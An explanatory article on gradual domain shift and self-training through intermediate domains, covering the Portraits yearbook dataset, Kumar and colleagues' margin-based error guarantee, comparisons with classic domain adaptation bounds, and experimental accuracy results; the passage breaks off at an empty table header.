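# Gradual domain shift and self-training through intermediate domains

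## What are gradual domain shift and self-training?

Gradual domain shift is a slow change in the data a machine learning model has to handle. Self-training updates a model on new, unlabeled data. The model predicts labels for the new examples, and its developers then train it on those predictions as if they were correct. Self-training can fail completely after one big change in the data, yet work well when the same change happens in small steps.

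A common test case is Portraits, a collection of 37,921 front-facing photographs of graduating students from American high school yearbooks. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected the photographs for *A Century of Portraits*. They come from 115 schools in 26 states and were taken between 1905 and 2013. Hairstyles changed from decade to decade and smiles grew much wider between the 1900s and the 1950s, while men wore suits throughout. The change was slow enough that neighboring years look alike. When Ginosar and colleagues trained a neural network to guess the year of a woman's portrait, it was exactly right only 11% of the time, but its median error was four years.

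Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, used the collection in an experiment. A small neural network learns to tell female from male students using the earliest 2,000 photos, taken from 1905 to 1935 (half for training, half for checking). Its accuracy falls from 98% on these early photos to 75% on 2,000 photos from 1969 to 1973. The network may also train on 14,000 photos from 1935 to 1969, but without their labels.

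A domain is a probability distribution over examples and their labels. The labeled photos from 1905 to 1935 come from the source domain, the photos from around 1970 come from the target domain, and the photos in between come from intermediate domains. Kumar and colleagues split the in-between photos into batches of 2,000, which makes seven intermediate domains. They chose the boundaries for convenience, and the boundaries don't mark sudden changes in the photos. In general, domains are numbered from 0 (the source) to T (the target), and only domain 0 has labels. "Gradual" means that the distance between each domain and the next stays below some small limit. Gradual domain adaptation is the problem of adapting a model from the source to the target with the help of the domains in between. In the standard form of the problem, which *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) summarizes,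 the intermediate data are real observations, not synthesized ones.

### The algorithm

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, put to use as a training label. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, took the class to which a neural network gave the highest probability and trained on it as if it were true. Written as a formula, self-training starts from a classifier h and unlabeled examples x₁ to xₙ, and produces a new classifier:

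h′ = the classifier f that minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), h(xᵢ) )

Here ℓ is a loss function, a penalty that grows as f's output departs from the pseudo-label h(xᵢ). This is ordinary supervised training, except that the labels come from h. Since h already fits all its own pseudo-labels, it isn't obvious why training on them would change the classifier. In practice, it changes because self-training rounds predictions to hard yes-or-no labels and uses regularization, meaning constraints that keep the classifier simple.

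Direct adaptation applies this step to the target data straight from the source model, once or several times over. Gradual self-training goes through the domains in order:

1. Fit a classifier h₀ to the labeled source data.
2. Use h₀ to pseudo-label domain 1, and fit h₁ to those labels.
3. Use h₁ to pseudo-label domain 2, fit h₂, and carry on in the same way through to the target domain.
4. Use the last classifier on the target.

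At every step, Kumar and colleagues also discard the 10% of examples on which the model is least confident, and they keep training the same network instead of starting afresh. On Portraits, the procedure reaches 84% accuracy on the target photos, against 77% for direct adaptation. Only step 1 uses human labels, so when the network gets to the photos from around 1970, the labels it last trained on are seven rounds removed from the human ones. Newer methods keep this loop and add to it, as *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) does.

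### What unlabeled data can reveal

Unlabeled photos don't necessarily help. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, stress that nobody can benefit from unlabeled data without assuming some relationship between the inputs and their labels. The usual choice is the cluster assumption, which says that the examples of each class bunch together in a region where data are dense, called a class cluster, and that a region with little data separates them from the other classes.

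Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made the idea precise. The parts of the input space where the data density is at least some chosen threshold form connected pieces, and the assumption is that the most likely label never changes within a piece. This suggests using unlabeled data to find the pieces, then labeling each piece by a majority vote of the few labeled examples in it. If the pieces were known exactly, the extra error from voting, counted inside the dense regions, would be at most 2·exp(−mδ²/2), where m is the number of labeled examples and δ is larger when each piece holds more data and has a more clear-cut label. This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows.

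Unlabeled data can form clear clusters without showing which label each cluster should get. Yearbook photos, for example, might fall into two clusters with nothing to indicate which one is "female". In ordinary semi-supervised learning, a few labeled examples from the same distribution settle this. Gradual domain adaptation has no labels after the source, so each domain's labels have to come from the previous classifier. This is why Kumar and colleagues, in the part of their theory where each class is a round Gaussian cloud, require the distance between the cloud centers to be large compared with how far they move in one step. Otherwise, unlabeled data alone could not distinguish classes that stayed still from classes that swapped places.

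The cluster assumption can also be false. Grandvalet and Bengio built a data set with two clean clusters in which the true class boundary ran through the middle of each one. A Gaussian mixture model, which fits one cloud per class, got steadily worse as they gave it more unlabeled examples. Their method held up, but only because cross-validation reduced the influence of the unlabeled data to almost nothing. Cross-validation needs labels, so a model adapting to drift without them can't use this safeguard.

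The margin is the distance between the data and the classifier's decision boundary. A linear classifier scores an example x as w·x + b and predicts from the sign of the score. If the length of w is at most R, any example with a score of 1 or more (or −1 or less) lies at least 1/R from the boundary. Limiting the weights while requiring scores of that size therefore ensures a margin of at least 1/R. The examples can then all move by any distance less than 1/R without crossing the boundary.

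### Self-training and confidence

Self-training is closely related to entropy minimization, which rewards a model for making confident predictions on unlabeled data. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99/1 split has about 0.06. Grandvalet and Bengio added the average entropy on unlabeled examples to the usual training objective, with an adjustable weight, and pointed out that an existing form of self-training was the special case in which that weight equals 1. A model can easily make confident predictions near the middle of a cluster, so the entropy term tends to push the decision boundary into the empty space between clusters.

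In an early experiment by Lee, a network was trained on 600 labeled handwritten digits, and its predictions on unlabeled digits had an average entropy of 0.035. Adding pseudo-labels cut the entropy to 0.007 and the error on test digits from 8.6% to 5.0%. But Lee's unlabeled digits came from the same distribution as the labeled ones, so most of the pseudo-labels were already correct.

A classifier can be confident and wrong. With two classes, self-training minimizes a loss that depends only on |w·x|, the absolute value of the score, which reflects how far an example lies from the boundary but not which side it is on. Replacing w with −w flips every prediction but leaves the loss unchanged, so a classifier that gets every example right has the same loss on unlabeled data as its negation, which gets every example wrong.

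### Kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. Longer hair and wider smiles in Portraits are mostly covariate shift. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same. Portraits also has some label shift. Kumar and colleagues plotted the share of female students over time and found that it changes, although their theory assumes that it stays constant.

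The labeling rule itself can also change, so that the same input should now get a different label. For example, if a mail provider decides on Monday that newsletters count as spam, the inbox looks the same as it did on Sunday, but some of the correct labels have changed. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) studies this problem in image recognition and notes that the stream of images may give no sign of the change. Self-training relies only on the inputs, so it cannot follow this kind of change.

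The theory of Kumar and colleagues allows the best decision boundary to differ from one domain to the next, so it does not require pure covariate shift. A region that belonged to one class early on may belong to the other later, provided that the clusters moved there in small steps. The method cannot handle points that stay in place while their labels change.

### How to measure a step

Whether a shift counts as gradual depends on the measure, and two measures can give opposite answers. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. Wasserstein distances take into account how far it moves. Across all the ways to move the mass of one distribution so that it matches the other, the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest possible average distance moved, and the infinity version, W∞, is the smallest possible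 maximum distance.

A set of 100 points starts at position 0 on a line. In one scenario, every point moves to 0.1. In the other, 98 points stay at 0 and two move to 5.

| | All 100 points move by 0.1 | Two points move by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 (the maximum) | 0.02 |
| W₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | 0.1 | 5 |

Total variation distance is maximal for the small shuffle and negligible for the pair of long jumps. W∞ is larger for the long jumps, and W₁ is the same for both. In the yearbook example, the left column corresponds to a batch in which everyone's hair is a bit longer than in the previous batch, and the right column corresponds to a batch from the 1930s with a few photos from 1973 mixed in.

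Kumar and colleagues measured W∞ separately for each class and took the larger of the two values as the size of the step. This distance suits the margin because if no example moves farther than the margin, no example that had the full margin can end up on the wrong side. It is also strict. In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) object that a few outliers can make W∞ very large between two distributions that look nearly the same and are close in W₁. Their own analysis uses the averaged versions of the distance.

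### Origins

Self-training is much older than the interest in gradual shift; *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) cites work on it from 1965. The gradual problem came out of computer vision. In *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*, Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko (2014) asked what to do when test data keep changing without clear boundaries between domains. They labeled two and a half hours of traffic camera images by whether cars were present, then classified images from the following days through changing light, fog, snow and the switch to infrared at night. Their method tracked a low-dimensional summary of the incoming images and kept aligning it with the same kind of summary of the labeled ones, without using pseudo-labels. In *Continuous Domain Adaptation*, Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) considered a self-driving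 car trained in sunshine as it slowly begins to rain, and *AdaGraph* (2019) tested continuous adaptation on Portraits and on photos of cars from 1980 to 2013. None of these methods came with a guarantee about the final error. A small shift is easier to absorb than a large one, but every step can add some error, so many small steps might well end up worse than one big jump. Kumar and colleagues were the first to prove a limit on the error of gradual self-training, in settings where direct adaptation can get every example wrong.

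## Why does self-training fail on one large shift and survive the same shift in small steps?

Kumar and colleagues prove that direct adaptation can get every example wrong, using a distribution with only two points, one per class, each making up half of the data. The positive point is at (1, 1) in the source domain, (1, 1/3) in the intermediate domain and (1, −1/3) in the target domain. The negative point is its mirror image through the origin, so it moves from (−1, −1) to (−1, −1/3) to (−1, 1/3).

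The first coordinate never changes, so its sign predicts the label correctly in all three domains. The second coordinate predicts the label just as well in the source domain, but it shrinks and then changes sign. In the yearbook photos, the suits that men wore throughout are like the first coordinate. A hairstyle that passed from one sex to the other over the decades would be like the second.

Nothing in the source data favors one coordinate over the other. Suppose training happens to produce the classifier with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, whose score is the second coordinate.

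| Domain | Positive point | Its score | Negative point | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | 1/3 | (−1, −1/3) | −1/3 |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | −1/3 | (−1, 1/3) | 1/3 |

Kumar and colleagues limit the length of w to 1 here, so R = 1 and the full margin, 1/R, is also 1. They train with the ramp loss, which depends on an example's score multiplied by its true label (+1 or −1). This signed score is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is 0 if the signed score is at least 1, and 1 if it is 0 or less. In between, the loss is 1 minus the signed score, so a correct prediction still has some loss if its signed score is below 1.

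The source classifier has a loss of 0 on the source domain. On the intermediate domain its loss is 2/3, even though both predictions are right, because both points are now only 1/3 from the boundary. On the target domain both predictions are wrong and the loss is 1, the maximum.

### Straight to the target

Direct adaptation first pseudo-labels the target points with the source classifier, which labels the positive point negative and the negative point positive. Self-training then fits a new classifier to these labels perfectly. For instance, w = (−1, 0) and b = 0 give scores of −1 and 1, so the training loss is zero.

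Any other classifier with zero training loss also has 100% error on the target, because to fit the swapped labels it has to score the positive point at −1 or lower and the negative point at 1 or higher.

Repeating self-training changes nothing, because the new classifier reproduces the labels it was trained on. More target data wouldn't help either, since the target domain contains only these two points. The source classifier at least had low confidence on the target, with scores of magnitude 1/3. After self-training, the scores have magnitude at least 1 and all have the wrong sign. Someone looking only at the training loss and the model's confidence would think the adaptation had gone very well.

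Direct adaptation can fail even with a better source classifier than the one in the example, which put all its weight on the wrong coordinate. A classifier with equal weights on both coordinates, the one with the largest margin on the source data, would have scored the positive target point at about 0.47, and direct adaptation would have succeeded. But Kumar and colleagues note that a simple extension of the example makes that classifier fail too. For instance, if the points keep moving by the same steps, the positive point is at (1, −5/3) two steps later, where the equal-weight classifier scores it at about −0.47 and direct adaptation fails.

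### By way of the intermediate domain

Gradual self-training begins with the points at (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3). The source classifier still labels both correctly, though by a small margin, and the next classifier must fit these pseudo-labels.

A classifier with weights w = (w₁, w₂) and bias b has zero ramp loss on this domain if the signed scores of both points are at least 1:

w₁ + w₂/3 + b ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂/3 − b ≥ 1

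Together, these require w₁ + w₂/3 to be at least 1 + |b|, and so at least 1. The old classifier fails this test, since its value is only 1/3. It can't get there by scaling up its weights, because the length of w may not exceed 1. (Without that limit, w = (0, 3) would pass the test, the decision boundary would stay where it was, and the target would come out all wrong again.)

The limit on the length leaves little room. Since w₁ is at least 1 − w₂/3 and w₁² + w₂² is at most 1,

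(1 − w₂/3)² + w₂² ≤ 1, which simplifies to w₂ · (10w₂/9 − 2/3) ≤ 0

This holds only if w₂ lies between 0 and 0.6, so w₁ is at least 0.8. Self-training will return a classifier in this range, such as (1, 0) or (0.8, 0.6), because these classifiers have the lowest possible loss. Most of the weight will then have moved to the first coordinate.

On the target, the signed score of the positive point is w₁ − w₂/3 + b, which equals (w₁ + w₂/3 + b) − 2w₂/3. The part in brackets is at least 1 and the part subtracted is at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.6. Replacing b with −b gives the same bound for the negative point. Every classifier that self-training could have produced on the intermediate domain therefore classifies both target points correctly. One more round of self-training, now on correct labels, brings the signed scores back to at least 1.

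Each of the two steps moves every point by 2/3, which is less than the margin of 1, so no point can cross the boundary in one step. The first step uses up two thirds of the margin, but retraining on the intermediate domain restores it before the second. Without the intermediate domain, the points move 4/3 at once, which is more than the margin, so they can cross the boundary.

### What the intermediate data add

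No method that has only the labeled source data and the unlabeled target data can be certain to solve the direct problem. The same data could come from a second world in which the label matches the sign of the second coordinate. There, (1, −1/3) is a negative example and (−1, 1/3) is a positive one. The method receives identical inputs in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier. Every target point that classifier gets right in one world, it gets wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, and the method can't guarantee an error below 50%.

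*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. If the source data don't reach some region of the target, two problems can agree on everything in the source and still have different labels in that region. One recent response it describes lets the learner either return a classifier with low error or reject the target sample.

In both worlds, a single linear rule labels every source and target example correctly, and no input ever changes its label. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under these two conditions, no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed unless the source and target inputs are also similar.

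Adding the intermediate domain and assuming that no point moves farther than the margin in one step rules out the second world, leaving only the first. In the second world, the positive point has to get from the right side, where its first coordinate is 1, to the left side, where it is −1. That is a jump of at least 2, which is three times the length of the actual steps and twice the margin.

Gradual self-training assumes that two classes don't suddenly trade places. As with the Gaussian clouds, unlabeled data can't show whether they have, so anyone who uses the method has to justify the assumption in some other way, such as from knowledge of how quickly fashions or sensors change.

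### The one-step guarantee

Real classes overlap, the source classifier makes mistakes, and the data are finite. Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues covers one step of self-training under these conditions. The old domain is P and the new one is Q. The assumptions are:

- There are two classes, in the same proportions in P and Q.
- The classifiers are linear, with the length of w at most R, and training minimizes the ramp loss.
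- The step ρ, which is the larger of the two classes' W∞ distances, is less than 1/R.
- The average squared length of the inputs is at most B².

Take a classifier h, pseudo-label n examples from Q with it, and let h′ be the classifier that fits those labels best. Write L(h, P) for the average ramp loss of h on P with the true labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

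L(h′, Q) ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] · L(h, P) + α* + [4BR + √(2 ln(2/δ))]/√n

The first term is the old loss times a factor that grows with the step. The second, α*, is the lowest loss any classifier in the family can achieve on Q, even with true labels. The third comes from having only n examples, and it shrinks as n grows. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error rate, so a bound on the loss also bounds the error rate.

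In the two-point example, the old loss and α* are both zero, so with unlimited data the new loss must be zero too. This agrees with the direct calculation.

#### Most points stay on the right side

The proof first bounds the number of wrong pseudo-labels. When an example moves by at most ρ, its score changes by at most ρR, since the length of w is at most R. The example can therefore end up on the wrong side only if its signed score was at most ρR before the move.

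Each example that close to the boundary already had a ramp loss of at least 1 − ρR. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples with a loss that high is at most the average loss, L(h, P), divided by 1 − ρR. (Similarly, if the people in a room have $10 on average, at most a tenth of them can have $100 or more.) So the share of wrong pseudo-labels, β, is at most L(h, P)/(1 − ρR).

The old classifier needs a low ramp loss, not just a low error rate. A classifier could label every example in P correctly even if all of them were very close to the boundary, and a tiny shift might then make all of its pseudo-labels wrong.

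#### A good classifier still fits the labels

By the definition of α*, some classifier h* in the family has loss α* on Q under the true labels. Replacing those with the pseudo-labels can raise its loss only on the examples whose pseudo-labels are wrong. These make up a share β of the data, and the ramp loss never exceeds 1, so h* has a loss of at most α* + β on the pseudo-labels. This part of the proof needs the cap of 1, because under an uncapped loss a few wrongly labeled examples far from the boundary could outweigh all the others.

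Self-training has no access to h*, but it picks the classifier h′ with the lowest loss on the pseudo-labeled sample. Apart from sampling error, h′ therefore also has a loss of at most α* + β on the pseudo-labels.

#### The new classifier has a margin again

The last part of the proof converts the loss on pseudo-labels back to the loss on true labels. The two sets of labels disagree on the same share β of the examples, and each disagreement again adds at most 1, so the true loss of h′ is at most α* + 2β plus the sampling term. This is the bound in the theorem.

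The result bounds the ramp loss, not just the error rate, so most examples in Q are classified correctly with a margin. The classifier h′ can therefore be used on the next domain as h was used on Q.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the wrong pseudo-labels twice, once when h* has to fit them and once when the true labels replace them, and not from the shift. The lemma on pseudo-labels in the original proof has an extra factor of 2. It bounds their error by 2/(1 − ρR) times the old loss, but its own proof gives 1/(1 − ρR). The theorem's factor of 2/(1 − ρR) follows from the bound that was proved, while the bound as stated would give 4/(1 − ρR).

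Kumar and colleagues show that the doubling can occur by constructing a data set on which one round of self-training raises the loss from α₀ to almost 2α₀ without any shift. The old classifier gives negative labels to a small group of positive examples just on the wrong side of its boundary. To fit these labels well, the new boundary moves into a neighboring group of positive examples that the old classifier had labeled correctly. So self-training can do worse than not adapting, even when the data stay the same.

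### How much the guarantee is worth

The factor depends on ρR, the step size as a fraction of the margin. The table shows the theorem's upper bound on the loss after one step, assuming that the old loss is 1%, a perfect classifier exists on Q, and data are unlimited.

| Step as a fraction of the margin | Wrong pseudo-labels, at most | New loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
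| 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 2/3 (as in the example) | 3% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 100% | no limit |

These numbers are useful for a single step of moderate size, but they get worse quickly over a long sequence because each further domain multiplies the loss.

The sampling term is harder to make small. With the values from the two-point example (B² = 2 and R = 1) and δ = 0.05, its numerator is about 8.4. The term is therefore about 0.19 for n = 2,000, the batch size that Kumar and colleagues used on Portraits, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 28,000 unlabeled examples. The two-point example needs only a handful of draws, because each point only has to appear once. The term is far too pessimistic for such easy data because it has to hold for any data that meet the assumptions.

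The ICML 2020 version of Kumar and colleagues' paper drops the restriction to linear classifiers and allows any family of models whose score changes by at most R when the input moves by a distance of 1. The proof is the same, because it used linearity only to limit how much the score changes. B here measures how flexible the model family is instead of how large the inputs are. A neural network can satisfy these conditions.

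The experiment on yearbook photos (Portraits) doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires that training find the exact minimum of the ramp loss, that class proportions stay constant, and that each step be smaller than 1/R. In Portraits the class proportions change, and Kumar and colleagues don't estimate ρ or R for their network. The gain over direct adaptation fits the explanation, but it doesn't test the bound. The theorem also uses every example, whereas the experiments discard the least confident ones. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this discarding with one term for errors among the accepted pseudo-labels and another for rejected inputs.

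### The margin as a speed limit

As the step ρ approaches 1/R, the factor 1/(1 − ρR) grows without bound, and at ρ = 1/R the guarantee no longer holds. The two-point example shows why. If the first step had been 1 instead of 2/3, both points would have landed on the source classifier's boundary with a score of 0, and the classifier could not have told them apart.

This limits how far the data can move in each step, not how far they can move in total. The total movement in the example is 4/3 of the margin, but it could be any multiple of the margin. Kumar and colleagues point out that if each domain has a perfect classifier with the full margin and data are unlimited, gradual self-training keeps an error of zero however far the data move.

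Developers can raise the speed limit by choosing a smaller R, but the separation between the classes caps how far they can raise it without loss. A positive example with a score of at least 1 and a negative example with a score of at most −1 differ in score by at least 2, so they must be at least 2/R apart. A classifier can therefore fit the data without loss only if the margin, 1/R, is at most half the gap between the classes. The intermediate points in the example are 2.11 apart, so the highest possible limit is 1.05, barely above the 1 that Kumar and colleagues use. Reducing R further would raise α*, because no classifier in the family could then separate the classes with the required margin.

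The theorem uses the larger of the two class distances, but the argument about scores also works for each class separately. *ADAPT* (2025) applies it this way to malware detection. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so its error factor is larger, and *ADAPT* gives this as the reason detectors usually miss malware more often than they flag harmless programs. That is plausible, but a larger upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is larger.

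Keeping each step within the limit is sufficient but not necessary. Points can move a long way without harm if they move parallel to the boundary or away from it. In the example, direct adaptation would have worked even with a jump longer than the margin if the source classifier had used the first coordinate. The limit protects against the worst direction of movement, since without labels nobody knows in advance how the data will move.

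Wang and colleagues later derived a different one-step result under weaker assumptions. They bound the difference between any classifier's errors on two neighboring domains by the distance between the domains, so a shift adds to the old error instead of multiplying it.

### Why the older bounds give no information here

Most domain adaptation theories from before 2020 base their guarantees on either the similarity of the source and target domains or the ratio of their densities. Both comparisons fail on the two-point example, for its small steps as well as its large one.

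Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the best-known bound based on similarity. Leaving out sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the family can achieve. The divergence d measures how different the two domains are relative to that family. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target.

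In the example, one classifier can use the sign of the first coordinate and the other the sign of the second. They agree on every source point and disagree on every target point, so their disagreement rates on the two domains differ by 1, and d/2 is 1. The source error and λ are both 0, so the bound on the target error is 100%, which holds for any classifier. The source classifier's target error is exactly 100%, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

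Applying this bound to each small step in turn doesn't work either. In the step from the source to the intermediate domain, one rule can be the sign of x₁ and another the sign of −x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. The second rule scores (1, 1) at 1 and (1, 1/3) at −1/3, with the opposite signs at the mirror points. So the two rules agree on the whole source domain and disagree on the whole intermediate domain, and the bound is again 100%, although the source classifier gets every intermediate example right. The divergence depends only on which side of a boundary the points fall and ignores their distance from it. The second rule's boundary passes within 0.45 of the source points, so a movement of 2/3 is enough to carry them across it.

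Ben-David and colleagues' bound has one practical advantage over Theorem 3.2. A developer can estimate its divergence from unlabeled samples, whereas measuring ρ exactly would take labels from the new domain, because ρ is a distance within each class. But the estimated divergence will often be large. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the bound is loose if a classifier can easily distinguish source examples from target examples. This is the case for yearbook photos, since the network of Ginosar and colleagues could often predict roughly when a portrait was taken.

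A popular family of methods tries to get around this by learning features that look the same in both domains and training on those. This can fail in the two-point example if the only feature is the sign of the second coordinate. The sign is positive for half of the source and half of the target, so the domains look identical, but a classifier that predicts every source label correctly from it gets every target label wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives another counterexample in which matching features and a small source error don't lead to a small target error.

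The other approach, importance weighting, reweights the source examples so that they resemble the target. Each example x gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of the two densities, where P is now the target distribution and Q the source. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove that this works when the weights are bounded, and that it also works, but converges more slowly, when only their average square is finite.

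In the two-point example, neither condition can hold. The source and target have no points in common, so every source example gets a weight of 0, leaving nothing to train on. The same is true between the source and the intermediate domain, however small the step, because a point that moves even slightly is no longer in the old domain.

Learning can also fail when the domains overlap. Cortes and colleagues trained on a mixture of two Gaussian clouds and tested on another mixture with wider clouds. Learning succeeded when the source clouds were 0.75 times as wide as the target clouds, but when they were 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. The few source examples far from the cloud centers got very large weights and disproportionately influenced which classifier the algorithm chose.

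The problem gets worse with the number of features. If the source and target are round Gaussian clouds of the same width, and each of 100 features shifts by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, even though the two distributions of any single feature largely overlap. Kumar and colleagues mention this exponential growth as a reason importance weighting performs poorly on such data. Their yearbook photos have 1,024 pixels each. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a source that fails to cover the target as typical of modern high-dimensional problems.

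Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that much of the literature assumes the density ratio is either bounded or known exactly, and they develop a method for ratios that are unknown and unbounded. The target must still lie where the source has some data, however little. In the two-point example, the source has no data where the target lies.

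## How much accuracy does gradual self-training recover in experiments?

Theorem 3.2 bounds the damage one step can do but doesn't predict accuracy on any real data set. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on four data sets, and gradual self-training beat direct adaptation on all of them, by as much as 55 percentage points on rotated digits. On yearbook photos, however, it recovered only 8.5 of the roughly 23 points the classifier had lost.

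### The standard tests

Most later experiments reuse data sets that Kumar and colleagues arranged for this purpose. Portraits is one of them, and there are three others.

Rotated MNIST is made from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues rotated the source images by 0 to 5 degrees, the intermediate images by steadily growing angles up to 60 degrees, and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appears at only one angle, so the network can't be trained on the same image at successive angles. The intermediate images come in 21 batches of 2,000, and the angle grows by about 2.6 degrees from one batch to the next.

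Cover Type is a table of forest locations, and the classifier predicts the kind of tree cover at each one from 54 features. Kumar and colleagues sorted the locations by distance to water, so the nearest 50,000 are the source and the farthest 50,000 are the target. Distance to water takes the place of time in this test.

The drifting Gaussians are synthetic data with two equally common classes, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Kumar and colleagues chose each cloud's starting and final positions and shapes at random, then moved the cloud in a straight line from start to finish. These clouds aren't round, unlike the ones in their theory.

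| | Gaussians | Rotated MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled source examples for training | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | from a domain of 50,000 |
| Unlabeled intermediate examples | 5,000 | 42,000 | 14,000 | 400,000 |
| Target examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Model | logistic regression | 3 convolutional layers | 3 convolutional layers | 2 hidden layers |

The image networks correctly classified 97% to 98% of held-out source images. Kumar and colleagues ran every method five times and chose the length of training using held-out labeled source images, without looking at the intermediate or target data.

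### Four ways to use the data

Kumar and colleagues compared the unadapted source model with three kinds of self-training: direct adaptation, self-training on all the unlabeled data pooled, and gradual self-training. The table gives the accuracy on the target in percent.

| | Gaussians | Rotated MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| Direct adaptation | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
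| Self-training on pooled data | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 | 64.3 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Oracle | not given | 91.5 | 92.3 | 79.6 |

The ICML version of Kumar and colleagues' paper gives the adapted and oracle results for Cover Type as gains over the source model, so the table shows the source accuracy plus those gains. The oracle is presumably the same network trained with true labels instead of pseudo-labels.

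Direct adaptation gained less than 2 points on every data set, even on the digits, where it had the most to gain.

Gradual self-training also uses more unlabeled data than ordinary direct adaptation, and the extra data might explain its advantage. Kumar and colleagues ruled this out in two ways. On the Gaussians and the digits, they generated extra target examples to give direct adaptation as many unlabeled examples as gradual self-training had in total. They couldn't generate more yearbook photos or forest data, but the pooled condition controls for data there because it uses the same unlabeled examples as gradual self-training, for the same number of rounds. The pooled condition also does more training, because every round goes through the whole pool. On Portraits, each photo is used in seven rounds instead of one.

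Pooled self-training differs from gradual self-training only in ignoring the order of the data, so the gap between them shows how much the order improves accuracy. The gain is 50 points on the digits, about 6 on both the Gaussians and Cover Type, and 5 on Portraits.

Pooling has the same problem as direct adaptation, because in the first round the source model has to label digits rotated by 50 degrees along with the nearly upright ones.

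The Gaussians are an exception, since pooling alone reaches 92.5%. The starting and final centers of the two clouds are nearly at right angles, and the clouds are small compared with the distances between them. A single linear classifier can therefore classify every domain correctly, which makes the problem much easier than the digits. Repeated self-training on the pool can apparently find a classifier that comes close to this.

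#### How firm the numbers are

The gains on rotated MNIST are far larger than the noise. On Portraits, the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap, at 83.8 ± 0.8 for gradual self-training and 78.9 ± 3.0 for pooling. These intervals reflect differences in initialization and training between the five runs. They don't include the uncertainty from sampling the target photos, which adds about 1.4 points either way for 2,000 photos. The results are less certain on Cover Type, where gradual self-training gains 7.6 ± 3.7 over the source model and pooling gains 1.5 ± 2.2.

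Part of gradual self-training's lead on Portraits depends on the training schedule. When Kumar and colleagues trained every method for 50% more epochs (passes through the data), direct adaptation's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.7% while gradual self-training stayed at about 84%, so the lead shrank from 7 points to 3. The order of the data still helps, but the main comparison somewhat understates how well direct adaptation can do.

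### What stays lost

After gradual self-training, the yearbook classifier still gets about 320 of the 2,000 target photos wrong, compared with about 490 for the source model. Its accuracy is 14 points below the 98% it had on photos from the source years.

The oracle also falls short of 98%, reaching 92.3%, so about 6 of those 14 points seem to come from photos that are harder for this small network, even with correct labels. The other 8.5 points seem to come from using pseudo-labels.

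Gradual self-training closes 94% of the accuracy gap between the source model and the oracle on rotated MNIST, half of it on Portraits, and 45% on Cover Type. One likely reason is that the MNIST digits rotate at a constant speed and the mix of classes stays about the same, whereas the yearbook photos in Portraits change at an uncontrolled rate and the share of women among them varies.

### Replications

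Three later papers repeated the experiments with other networks or other splits of the data. They are independent of Kumar and colleagues but not of one another, because Han Zhao is an author of all three.

Wang and colleagues ran the original code 20 times per setting and extended Portraits to photos from 2013. They also added a data set, Color-Shift MNIST, in which the pixel values of the digits rise gradually from the range 0 to 1 to the range 1 to 2. On all four data sets, the target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

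*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares direct adaptation with gradual self-training through up to four intermediate domains, over five runs. It rotates digits by 45 degrees instead of 60. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) mainly tests a family of training algorithms, but also reports results for gradual self-training with Adam, a standard optimizer. Its table doesn't include direct adaptation, so the comparison here is with its unadapted source model.

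| | Starting point | Rotated MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
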